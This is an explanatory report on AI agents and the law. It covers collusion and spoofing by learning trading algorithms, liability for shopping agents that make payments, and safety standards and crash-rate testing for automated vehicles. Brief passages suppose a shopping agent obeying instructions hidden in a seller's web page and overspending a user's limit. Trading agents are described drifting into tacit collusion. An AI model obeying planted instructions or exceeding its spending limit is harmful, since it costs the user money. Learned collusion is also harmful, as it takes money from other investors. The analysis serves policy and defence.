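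In noisier markets the extra profit came from a learning error that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". An aggressive order sometimes coincides with bad luck and loses a lot of money. The agent then gives that order a very low estimated value, stops using it, and never finds out that it was a good choice on average. Good luck does not cause a matching error, because the agent keeps using an order that did well until the estimate comes back down. Aggressive orders are more exposed to luck, so the agents gradually abandon them. When the experimenters forced one agent to trade more aggressively for one period, it made more money, and the other lost some but did not retaliate. The first agent then returned to its cautious habits.

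Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, while according to the Wharton paper's abstract there is no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest for the noisy markets, where each agent makes a mistake that happens to suit the others. In the quieter markets, the agents behave much more like a cartel, even without an agreement. Whether the behaviour is called collusion also makes no difference to the people on the other side of the trades. In one quiet-market experiment, the two agents' gains came almost entirely from the investors who did not follow the news.

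### Would it happen in a real market?

The most obvious problem is that the simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and no real market stays the same for that long. Newer algorithms may need far fewer periods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that two algorithms setting the prices of goods could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of those simulations, the punishments the algorithms had learned made it unprofitable to undercut the other for one period. But demand in that model had no random element, and a securities market has a lot of randomness.

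The number of firms also matters. The main experiments by Dou and colleagues had two speculators, and the extra profit shrank in experiments with more, up to nine. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), nearly all research on algorithmic collusion assumes that every firm runs the same algorithm, and most of it has only two firms, although theory and laboratory experiments with people both find that collusion gets harder with more firms. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) notes that in many studies the algorithms experiment less and less until their strategies stop changing. Collusion that survives only under those conditions might not last among firms that keep retraining their models.

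In an earlier version of the trading paper, Dou and colleagues defend the assumption of identical algorithms by arguing that firms often build on similar underlying models, and that a firm with a better algorithm would hold it back because rivals would copy it and everyone's profits would disappear. The first claim is plausible, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise warns that agents trained on similar data may share their errors. The second is weak because a firm with a better algorithm can profit until the others catch up, which is the same temptation as in the table's last row.

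The way trading models are trained also makes it hard to see how they would learn to monitor and punish each other. Firms often train them in simulated markets before using them with real money, so two firms' models may not interact until training is finished. Each model can acquire the learning error alone, so that error is the more likely of the two to appear in practice, and it is also harder to recognise under competition law.

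Direct evidence is much stronger for shops than for securities. *Who Leads and Who Collects* calls the evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice substantial. Most of the work on securities is still simulation. In research by Cont and Xiong, described in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), simulated market makers that learn settled on wider gaps between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the wholesale markets standards body FMSB, describes the use of more advanced AI in financial markets as "relatively nascent". Regulators probably have some time, but they cannot count on much warning, because a market where everyone trades a little too cautiously looks quite normal.

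### Repairing the market rules

One solution is to prohibit orders based on their effect, regardless of intent, as the EU's civil rules on manipulation largely do. A regulator could then use order records alone to act against a model that spoofs, and the firm could not defend itself by saying that nobody had planned it. The main objection is that many honest orders also mislead people. A market maker that withdraws its offers when news breaks leaves a false picture of supply, though it has done nothing wrong. In Coscia's appeal, the court relied partly on the intent requirement when it rejected his claim that the law was too vague and invited arbitrary enforcement. That claim would be much stronger if Congress removed the requirement from a crime that carries prison. An effects test is easier to justify where the penalty is a fine or the return of profits.

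Tacit collusion is harder to define by its effect. In the simulation, Dou and colleagues could calculate what competitive profits would have been because they knew the asset's true value. Nobody knows an asset's true value in a real market, so a regulator would have trouble showing that trading had been too cautious.

A duty to supervise shifts attention to how people at the firm chose the reward, what they tested, and whether they watched the results. This keeps the idea of fault, and Byrd shows one way a careful firm could prevent spoofing. Byrd trained a detector on sequences of 20 actions, some of them from the hand-written spoofing program, and reduced the learning agent's reward whenever its behaviour resembled spoofing. The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have. But such a detector recognises only tactics for which somebody has examples.

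Firms in Europe and Britain already have a duty to control their trading algorithms, but they meet it unevenly. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports on a review of ten trading firms by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, which found weaknesses in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse. A-Team Insight points out that AI makes this surveillance harder because current systems look for identifiable actors, trade patterns, communications and intent, all of which autonomous agents complicate. Supervision inside one firm may also miss collusion entirely, because each firm sees only its own model making a reasonable profit. Dou and colleagues warn that one precaution, limiting an algorithm's memory, might prevent it from learning to punish rivals but make the learning error more severe.

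Strict liability would make the firm pay for harm its model causes, even if the firm had been careful. The firm chose to use the model and keeps the profits, so it has the best reason and the best opportunity to prevent harm. Victims would not have to reconstruct how the model learned. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal, for example, rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that strict liability would discourage firms from using AI agents at all unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Strict liability also works poorly when several models cause a loss together and no single firm's share is clear.

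For spoofing, the best combination seems to be a civil rule based on effects, a duty to supervise, and criminal penalties only for people who intended the deception or knowingly let it continue. This would leave tacit collusion largely unaddressed. The Dutch markets authority (AFM) comes close to this position in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), which holds that firms remain fully accountable for self-learning models. The AFM also wants a debate on whether supervisors need extra powers when interactions between models disrupt the market.

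### Who authorised the payment?

Customers are also handing decisions to software. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* reports that at least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, when no regulator had written rules specifically for the practice. When an agent shops for its user, the most important legal question is whether the user authorised the payment, because that usually determines whether the bank or the customer bears a loss.

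In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. A consumer who loses a card and reports it within two business days of finding out is liable for at most $50. But if the consumer gave somebody the card or code, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even to a relative or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed.

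European law requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. The customer sees both before approving, and the bank's system generates a code that is valid only for that pair, so it stops working if a fraudster changes either one.

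Both sets of rules assume that a person knows what they are paying for at the moment of payment, but an agent is most useful when the person does not know this.

### Buying a pair of boots

Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to buy waterproof walking boots in her size for no more than 150 dollars or euros, depending on where she lives. She goes to bed, and the agent searches the shops.

A consumer in the United States might save her debit card with the company that provides her AI agent. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent cannot be the person to whom she gave her card. The regulation does not settle whether the agent is her tool, in which case she made the payment herself, or whether the provider is the person with her card.

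The agent pays $139 for boots that turn out not to be waterproof. The payment was authorised on both readings, and the bank made no error, because it sent the right sum to the right shop. Ana's complaint is about the choice of boots, which Regulation E does not cover.

The shop delivered exactly what the agent had ordered. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, automated agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. If she had used a credit card, she could have disputed goods that were not delivered as agreed, but these were. She can rely on the shop's returns policy, if it has one, or make a claim against the agent's provider under the provider's own terms. In the EU, she could usually return boots bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right does not cover plane tickets or hotel bookings for particular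 dates.

In Europe the difficulty comes earlier, when Ana gives her instructions. She does not yet know the exact price or the shop, so she has nothing specific to approve. The agent could wake her to confirm a payment of €139 to a named shop. The rules would then work as intended, though her approval still would not cover the kind of boots. Otherwise the payment has to fit an exemption. Banks may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, for payees on a customer's trusted list, and for payments they judge to be low-risk if their fraud rates are low enough. The low-risk exemption might allow the €139 payment, but it would leave no record that Ana had approved anything.

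Suppose the agent ignores the limit and spends 189. If American law treats the provider as the person with her card, the commentary on relatives and co-workers seems to apply, and Ana bears the loss. European law treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. If Ana had set the limit with her bank, she would have a good argument that the payment was unauthorised, and the bank would normally have to refund it by the end of the next business day. If she told only the agent about the limit, the answer is much less certain, because the bank never knew about it.

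The hardest case is an attack on the agent. A dishonest seller might hide instructions in a web page for any visiting agent to buy an overpriced pair. Regulation E protects a consumer when a thief obtains the card by fraud, but this seller never obtained it. Ana had given the agent permission to use the card, but she would have refused this purchase. Neither the American nor the European rules plainly cover this case.

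### What a signed mandate proves

Payment companies have tried to fill some of these gaps with better records. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, with the support of more than 60 companies. The protocol relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital records. Anyone checking a mandate can tell which key signed it and whether the text has changed since.

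The first version of the protocol has three kinds of mandate. If Ana is present at the checkout, the shop signs a list of the goods and the price, and she approves it by signing a "cart mandate" on her device. If she will be absent, she signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, which sets out what the agent may buy, at what price and until when. A "payment mandate" shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether a person was present.

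The card networks' schemes focus more on identifying the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can restrict to one agent and to limits the cardholder sets. In October 2025 Visa added its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which agents sign their requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot.

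These designs would deal well with the agent that spent 189, because the shop, the network or the bank could check the limit and refuse the payment. They would also help with the wrong boots if Ana's mandate specified "waterproof" and the shop's signed list showed that the boots were not. She would then have good evidence that the agent had made a mistake. If she had asked for "decent boots for wet weather", the records would prove very little.

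A signature shows that somebody used Ana's key, but not that Ana read and understood the text, or why the agent chose a particular product. If a hidden instruction steered the agent towards a bad purchase within her limits, every signature would still be valid, and the records might count against her in a dispute. An intent mandate also does not fit easily with the European rule, because it sets a price ceiling rather than a specific amount and may not name a payee.

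Above all, a mandate does not determine who pays when something goes wrong. Blycha and colleagues make this point about the protocols that agents use to communicate and prove their identity. These can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a public register that ties each agent to an identified legal person. If the agent were registered, Ana would at least have somebody to pursue.

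Regulators have so far relied mostly on existing rules. According to Finance Magnates, the FCA's 2026 review of AI, led by Sheldon Mills, proposes no AI-specific regulation. It builds on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their parts of the business. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), a UK parliamentary committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach and urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing rules apply to AI. AFM recommends that supervisors define clear standards of accountability before firms deploy AI trading agents at scale.

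Existing rules work best when a regulated firm, such as a broker, runs the agent. Ana's purchase involved a bank, a card network, a shop and the software company whose product chose the boots, and that company may not be a financial firm.

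## Choosing the standard an automated driver must meet

Anyone approving an automated driving system (ADS) needs a standard of driving to compare it with. Human drivers are the obvious comparison, but they range from driving instructors to drunk drivers, so someone must first decide which of them the system has to match.

### Four possible standards

The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three options from Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform. A self-driving vehicle could be required to be safer overall than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful one, or as safe as a driver who does not cause a "fault accident", one for which that driver is to blame. UN rules also use a fourth standard, which requires the vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk.

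The average for human drivers includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk, so an automated driver can beat it and still drive worse than a sober person who is paying attention. A standard based on fault doesn't count crashes that other people cause, even if a better driver would have avoided them.

Suppose two fleets of driverless cars cover the same distance on the same roads. Over that distance, average drivers would have 300 injury crashes, and competent and careful drivers would have 180.

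| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 200 | 320 |
| Crashes the fleet caused | 20 | 0 |
| Safer than the average driver? | Yes | No |
| As safe as a competent and careful driver? | No | No |
| As safe as a driver who causes no fault accident? | No | Yes |

Fleet A has a third fewer crashes than average drivers but fails the other two tests. Fleet B might consist of cars that brake unnecessarily and are often hit from behind. The driver behind is usually legally at fault in such crashes.

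Whether either fleet is free from unreasonable risk depends on the definition of "unreasonable". The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, defines unreasonable risk as overall risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Under that definition, the fourth standard is the same as the second, and both fleets fail it.

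The invented figure of 180 would be the hardest to find in practice because police crash records do not separate competent and careful drivers from the rest. A crash count can therefore show that a fleet beats the average, but cannot easily show more.

### The British choice

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the standard. The Commissions concluded that ministers should decide, because the acceptable level of risk is a political question.

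In August 2022 the government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* reports that 56% of responses supported this, 39% opposed it and 5% were neutral. Only 66 responses were clear enough to classify, about 37 in favour and 26 against, and officials inferred each respondent's position from open-ended answers. None of the opponents thought the standard was too strict.

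The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then required a statement of safety principles, written to secure two things. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain must be better than it would be without them. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 that sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, as a minimum. Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

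1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
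9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the particular territory where they operate

The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to these principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must assess the whole fleet against them every year. None of them has a pass mark. An examiner could judge most of them by watching one vehicle drive, but not the sixth, which concerns the whole fleet's effect on the country's roads.

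The tenth principle comes closest to defining the human standard. Under it, any comparison with human drivers should use data from similar places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This limits the use of American crash statistics, which the consultation cites as evidence that one company's vehicles outperform the average driver.

Some respondents had asked for a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government declined because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Crash rates also vary by type of road, some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and the results would arrive only after the vehicles were in use. These are good reasons not to make a number the test for authorisation, but weaker reasons for having no target at all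 once fleets are large.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a membership body for transport technology, supports the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation". In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) addressed the separate decision of whether to consent to driverless passenger services in the capital. Its criteria include road danger, congestion, accessibility and passenger safeguarding, the last three of which are mostly outside the national principles. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published its response or a final statement.

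### Is the standard too low?

Critics see competent and careful driving as a modest standard, since the law already expects it of everyone with a licence. They think a machine should do better because it never gets tired and can have sensors pointing in every direction. Some respondents in 2022 wanted no deaths or serious injuries. Others wanted to compare the machine with a person driving a modern car fitted with driver assistance. Their point is strong because a benchmark based on people in older cars would make an automated car look better than it should. The Department for Transport itself cites a finding that low-speed emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 38%.

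The consultation cites research by DG Cities, an urban innovation company, which found that public support for these vehicles could increase significantly if they were made safer than careful and competent drivers.

Developers answer that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure one, and that such a standard would not match the emerging international rules. The government accepts this and argues that extra British requirements would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. One respondent warned that people may drive more aggressively around an automated car that is too cautious.

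In both 2022 and 2025, respondents also asked what the chosen standard, "careful and competent", meant, and no clear definition emerged. When the government asked in 2025 what would characterise a higher standard, many answers described the same behaviours. In workshops that the department commissioned, members of the public suggested one usable benchmark, the advanced driving exam.

The harm from delaying self-driving vehicles depends on how many the delay would keep off the road. In 2022, 1,711 people died on British roads. If self-driving vehicles did 1% of the driving and had half the usual death rate, a year's delay would lead to about nine more deaths. A larger fleet would increase both the harm from delay and the harm from a standard that was too low. This favours starting with the standard of a competent and careful driver and raising it before the vehicles become common. The government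 could do so without a new Act, because the standard is in statutory guidance and the existing Act allows a higher one. However, companies may resist a change once they have designed their systems to the first standard.

### Making the phrase testable

The UN's draft Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems also uses the competent and careful driver as its general standard. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and, according to the United Nations, it counts as adopted after six months unless enough treaty members object.

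Guidance for applying the regulation is still in progress at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes these rules. The UK's May proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), named two ways to apply the standard. One compares the system with a reference driver, a simulated human with fixed reactions. The other judges the system's behaviour, much as an examiner judges a learner driver. A later version, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, does not assume either is better and lets manufacturers combine them, as long as they explain how they apply the standard and allow for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a version dated 13 November. Adoption could follow in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

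### The reference driver in a cut-in

A cut-in happens when a car in the next lane suddenly moves into the space ahead. Regulation No. 157 requires a lane-keeping system not to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Its guidance on which collisions are preventable uses two simulated drivers. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the system should too.

The first simulated driver notices a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under two seconds.

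If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h cuts in ahead of it, the gap closes at 5.56 metres per second until the driver brakes.

| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

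The reference driver therefore avoids the crash if the gap is at least 10 metres when the drift becomes noticeable. The driver uses up nearly two-thirds of that distance before the brakes come on. If the other car were travelling at only 20 km/h, the driver would need about 24 metres.

The regulation also has a separate formula for the machine. The system must avoid the crash if the time to collision is greater than

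closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

with the closing speed in metres per second. The time to collision counts from the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, and the rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In this example the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. That is exactly the distance a car needs if it continues at the same speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

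The 10 metres and the 4.5 metres apply at different moments, so they can't be compared directly. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, and the other car is 1.85 metres wide and moves sideways at 1 metre per second, it takes 0.75 seconds to get from the first point to the second. The gap shrinks by 4.2 metres in that time. If the gap was 9 metres at the start, the reference driver hits the other car while still going about 14 km/h faster, so by that measure the crash was unpreventable. But 4.8 metres would remain at the second point, so the formula requires the machine to avoid the crash.

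The result reverses if the other car drifts at half that speed. The reference driver is already braking by the second point and can avoid the crash with less than 2 metres left. The formula does not cover this case. In effect, the machine has to satisfy the formula in quick cut-ins and match the reference driver in slow ones.

Neither requirement exceeds human ability. The machine has at least 1.07 seconds before it must brake (0.72 seconds of visible movement plus the 0.35 seconds in the formula), compared with 1.15 seconds for the reference driver. According to the regulation, machines may avoid some crashes that are classed as unpreventable for people, which supports the critics who think a human standard is too low.

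### How human is the reference driver?

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both simulated drivers on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, a slower car cut in and the human braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars, removed the human's braking and let each simulated driver respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

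The first simulated driver did worse than the humans. It braked later than they had in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, typically by half a second, and it crashed in three. In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model responds only to the other car's position and has a fixed reaction time, so it cannot respond faster when the danger is more urgent.

The second simulated driver in the regulation predicts whether the cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the risk. It never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans had, and in five events more than two seconds earlier. It once braked for a car still two lanes away.

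The researchers chose events in which the human had avoided a crash. This did little to bias the comparison against the models, because only three of the 685 cut-ins in the original search were crashes. Two-thirds of the human drivers were under 35 and probably less experienced than most drivers, so a competent and careful driver should have done at least as well as they did.

An approver who relies on the first model may excuse an ADS for a crash that ordinary people would have avoided. The formula for the machine corrects some of this leniency in quick cut-ins, but only for lane-keeping. An approver who relies on the second model may blame an ADS for a crash that no human could have prevented, because the model had already slowed down for a movement that a person would reasonably ignore. Both models respond only by braking, and the regulation applies them to just three situations: cut-ins,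 a car ahead leaving the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead braking hard. An approver therefore cannot use them to judge how an ADS handles other situations, such as meeting a cyclist at a junction.

### Judging behaviour as an examiner would

A behaviour-based assessment can cover the cyclist. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle designs, adapted the framework used by driving examiners into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. According to *Automated vehicles*, officials will first use these competencies to consider permits for commercial pilots and expect them to support full authorisation later.

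The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar assessment for automated lane keeping. It defines a competent and careful driver as someone good enough to enter the examiner training programme at the CBR, the Dutch driving test organisation. This gives assessors a real group of people to compare the machine with. The definition also seems much stricter than "competent and careful" sounds, since most licensed drivers would presumably not qualify. Two countries could therefore apply the same UN standard and expect quite different driving.

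A vehicle's behaviour is easier to assess before it goes into service than its crash rate, and covers things that crash records miss, such as whether a car leaves a nervous cyclist enough room. Judging vehicles by behaviour also matches how people think about driving. Participants in the British workshops described careful and competent driving by what drivers do, and rarely by statistics or outcomes.

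Good driving in ordinary conditions is weaker evidence of safety for a learned model than for a person. The British government reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This is a fair assumption for people, because someone who handles an ordinary roundabout well will probably also recognise an overturned lorry. A learned model may handle the roundabout perfectly and fail to recognise the lorry, and every car with the same software will share the fault. Examiners also cannot stage many emergencies on a public road.

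The two methods therefore work best together. A reference driver gives exact results for a few dangerous situations, and an examiner can judge everything else, though less exactly. The UN guidance lets a manufacturer use only one, so an approval authority should ask why the other is missing, especially if the manufacturer has chosen a lenient reference driver.

### Why finance has no careful trader

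No financial regulator asks whether a trading algorithm trades as well as a competent and careful trader would. That standard would be hard to define because careful traders often disagree, whereas careful drivers respond to a cut-in in much the same way. Many trades happen because one careful trader wants to sell what another wants to buy. Profit is not a reliable test either, since a careful trader can lose money and a spoofer can make it. The closest human benchmark is probably the "prudent investor" rule in American trust law, but it governs how trustees invest other people's money, not how software places orders.

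Financial rules instead limit the harm an algorithm can do to markets and clients. In Europe, for example, a firm must obey the ban on misleading signals and have limits that stop its algorithms from sending erroneous orders or disrupting the market. Firms also owe duties to their clients, such as getting them the best available result when carrying out their orders. A tester can check a limit on order size far more exactly than whether a car drives carefully. But an algorithm can stay within its order limits and still buy a client's shares at poor prices, which only the duty to the client addresses.

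## Testing an automated driving system and counting its crashes

Once an approver has settled on a standard, someone has to show that a particular automated driving system (ADS) meets it. Before launch, the evidence comes from simulators, test tracks and supervised driving on public roads. After launch, the company and outside researchers can also count crashes. Testers can check how the system handles events that almost never happen, but only if they have thought of them. Crash counts include unforeseen events too, though the fleet has to drive a huge distance before researchers can learn much about the worst ones.

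### Simulator, track and public road

In a simulator, software feeds the ADS artificial sensor data, or a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and calculates how the car would move in response. Engineers can run thousands of cut-ins overnight and repeat them after a software update. They can also recreate crashes that would be too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

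These results are only as reliable as the simulation. Many simulations replay traffic recorded by a real car, and that traffic can't react to what the ADS does. If the ADS brakes earlier than the original car did, the car behind it continues on its recorded path and can hit it. Engineers can replace the recording with simulated drivers who react, but then they have to make assumptions about how people behave.

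A track test uses the real car, including its sensors, tyres and brakes. Testers can pull a dummy pedestrian across its path and measure the gap left between them to the centimetre. But they may manage only a few dozen runs a day, the track is much less cluttered than a street, and the dummy doesn't hesitate at the kerb as a real pedestrian might.

Testing on public roads exposes an automated driving system to hesitant pedestrians, bad weather and drivers who break the rules. But testers cannot schedule the events they most need to see, and the human supervisor takes over just when a situation becomes informative. Waymo has therefore simulated what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators aboard and lists only one collision in which the Waymo vehicle rear-ended another, which occurred in simulation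 after another driver cut in and immediately braked.

Most developers combine all these methods. Engineers put scenes from road driving into the simulator and vary them until the ADS fails or nearly fails. The track team then repeats a sample of the hard cases with a real car. When the track results differ from the simulator's, the engineers correct the simulator.

### Building a scenario catalogue

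The European Commission sorts test scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and manufacturers have to describe how they selected them. A car merging with plenty of room is a nominal scenario, low sun that blinds the cameras is a critical scenario, and a sensor that stops working is a failure scenario.

The catalogue starts from the operational design domain, which for a driverless shuttle might be city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or rain. Engineers list the road layouts the shuttle will meet, the other road users and what they might do, and the possible weather and light. They combine these lists into scenarios, such as a cyclist passing on the inside as the shuttle turns, and draw others from crash records and recorded traffic. They then give each scenario a range of values, such as gaps from 5 to 40 metres, and choose specific values for each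 test.

The number of tests grows very quickly as engineers vary more quantities. Trying ten values for each of five quantities in a cut-in takes 100,000 tests. At 20 runs a day, a track team would need nearly 14 years to finish them. A simulator can run them all, and engineers can save time by concentrating on the boundary between a near miss and a crash. Even so, ten values may be too few to reveal a fault that appears only at one angle of the sun.

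A manufacturer can argue that the catalogue covers enough by showing that every item in the operational design domain appears in at least one test. This is easy to check but fairly weak evidence, because many failures come from combinations of conditions. A shuttle may cope with rain and roadworks separately, yet fail when wet reflective signs dazzle its cameras at night. Testing every pair of conditions is a better minimum.

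Engineers can make a stronger argument by comparing the catalogue with real traffic. Suppose that in 10,000 recorded encounters, 30 kinds appeared exactly once. By the Good–Turing formula, a standard statistical estimate, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would then meet about 300 unfamiliar ones a day at first. But the estimate depends on how finely engineers divide encounters into kinds. If they use only broad categories, such as "cyclist ahead", almost nothing looks new. The estimate also makes no distinction between harmless new encounters and lethal ones.

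Once the manufacturer has frozen the software, the approver can test the catalogue more directly by choosing scenarios the manufacturer has not seen. If the ADS does much worse on these than on the catalogue, its catalogue results have little value.

### Checking the simulator against the track

EU rules include criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains", the Commission's term for simulation programs and the models inside them. Any such check mainly involves repeating physical tests in the simulator and comparing the results. Engineers should set the permitted error beforehand and use track runs that they did not use to tune the simulator.

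Suppose they run four cut-ins and allow an error of half a metre in the smallest gap between the cars.

| Cut-in test | Smallest gap on the track | Smallest gap in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 40 km/h | 3.1 m | 3.2 m |
| Dry road, 60 km/h | 2.4 m | 2.6 m |
| Wet road, 40 km/h | 2.2 m | 2.5 m |
| Wet road, 60 km/h | 0.6 m | 1.7 m |

The simulator passes on average, with an error of just over 0.4 metres. But it is badly wrong in the most dangerous case, and every error makes the car look safer than it is. An approver could reasonably accept this simulator for dry roads but reject its results for fast driving on wet roads until the engineers improve the tyre model. Real track runs also vary, so the team should repeat each one several times before attributing a difference to the simulator.

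A simulation can match the final gap between two vehicles and still be wrong, because its errors can cancel out. A simulated car might detect the other vehicle too late but brake too hard, and end up with the right gap. In another scenario the same two errors could add up. Engineers therefore also need to compare when the simulated and real cars detected the danger, when they began to brake and how hard they braked.

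Some parts of a simulator are harder to check than simulated tyres. Artificial camera images have to reproduce glare, dirt and spray closely enough that the ADS reacts as it would to real images. Simulated pedestrians and drivers also have to react realistically. Engineers need recordings of real traffic to check this, because dummies on a test track can't show how people react. Simulators are most useful for events too dangerous or too rare to stage, but for those events there may be no physical result to compare with the simulation.

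### How many miles prove a low crash rate?

Driving the ADS and counting its crashes avoids these problems, but it takes a very long time. If crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the fleet has to drive far enough that a fleet with rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

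e^(−rm) = 0.05, so rm ≈ 3 and m ≈ 3 ÷ r

The research organisation RAND applied this to American roads in 2016. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes RAND's calculation that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so under 4 million miles without one would be enough.

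A fleet that has had deaths must drive farther than one that has had none to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. With one death, the upper limit on the expected number of deaths is 4.74, the value of x for which e^(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.05. Dividing 4.74 by the human rate gives the required distance.

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
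|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion |

A company planning a trial also has to ask how likely a good system is to pass. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over a distance in which people would cause n deaths, the fleet should have 0.8n, with a standard deviation of √(0.8n). At 95% confidence, the difference has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations:

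0.2n = 1.645 × √(0.8n), so n ≈ 54

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND gives the same figure for a 20% improvement. Even after that many miles, the fleet has only about an even chance of passing, because bad luck is as likely as good. It needs about 11 billion miles for a four-in-five chance.

A much safer system needs far fewer miles. If its true death rate is 80% lower, the fleet has an 87% chance of two deaths or fewer in 578 million miles, which is few enough to pass. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticises RAND and others for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate at such low counts. This doesn't affect the table above or the 87%, which come from exact probabilities.

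These calculations treat the human rate as known, which is reasonable when people have driven billions of miles in the same cities. Comparing two driverless fleets, or two versions of the same software, is harder because chance affects both counts. For a 50% chance of detecting a 20% difference in death rates, each fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, more than twice as many as for the comparison with people.

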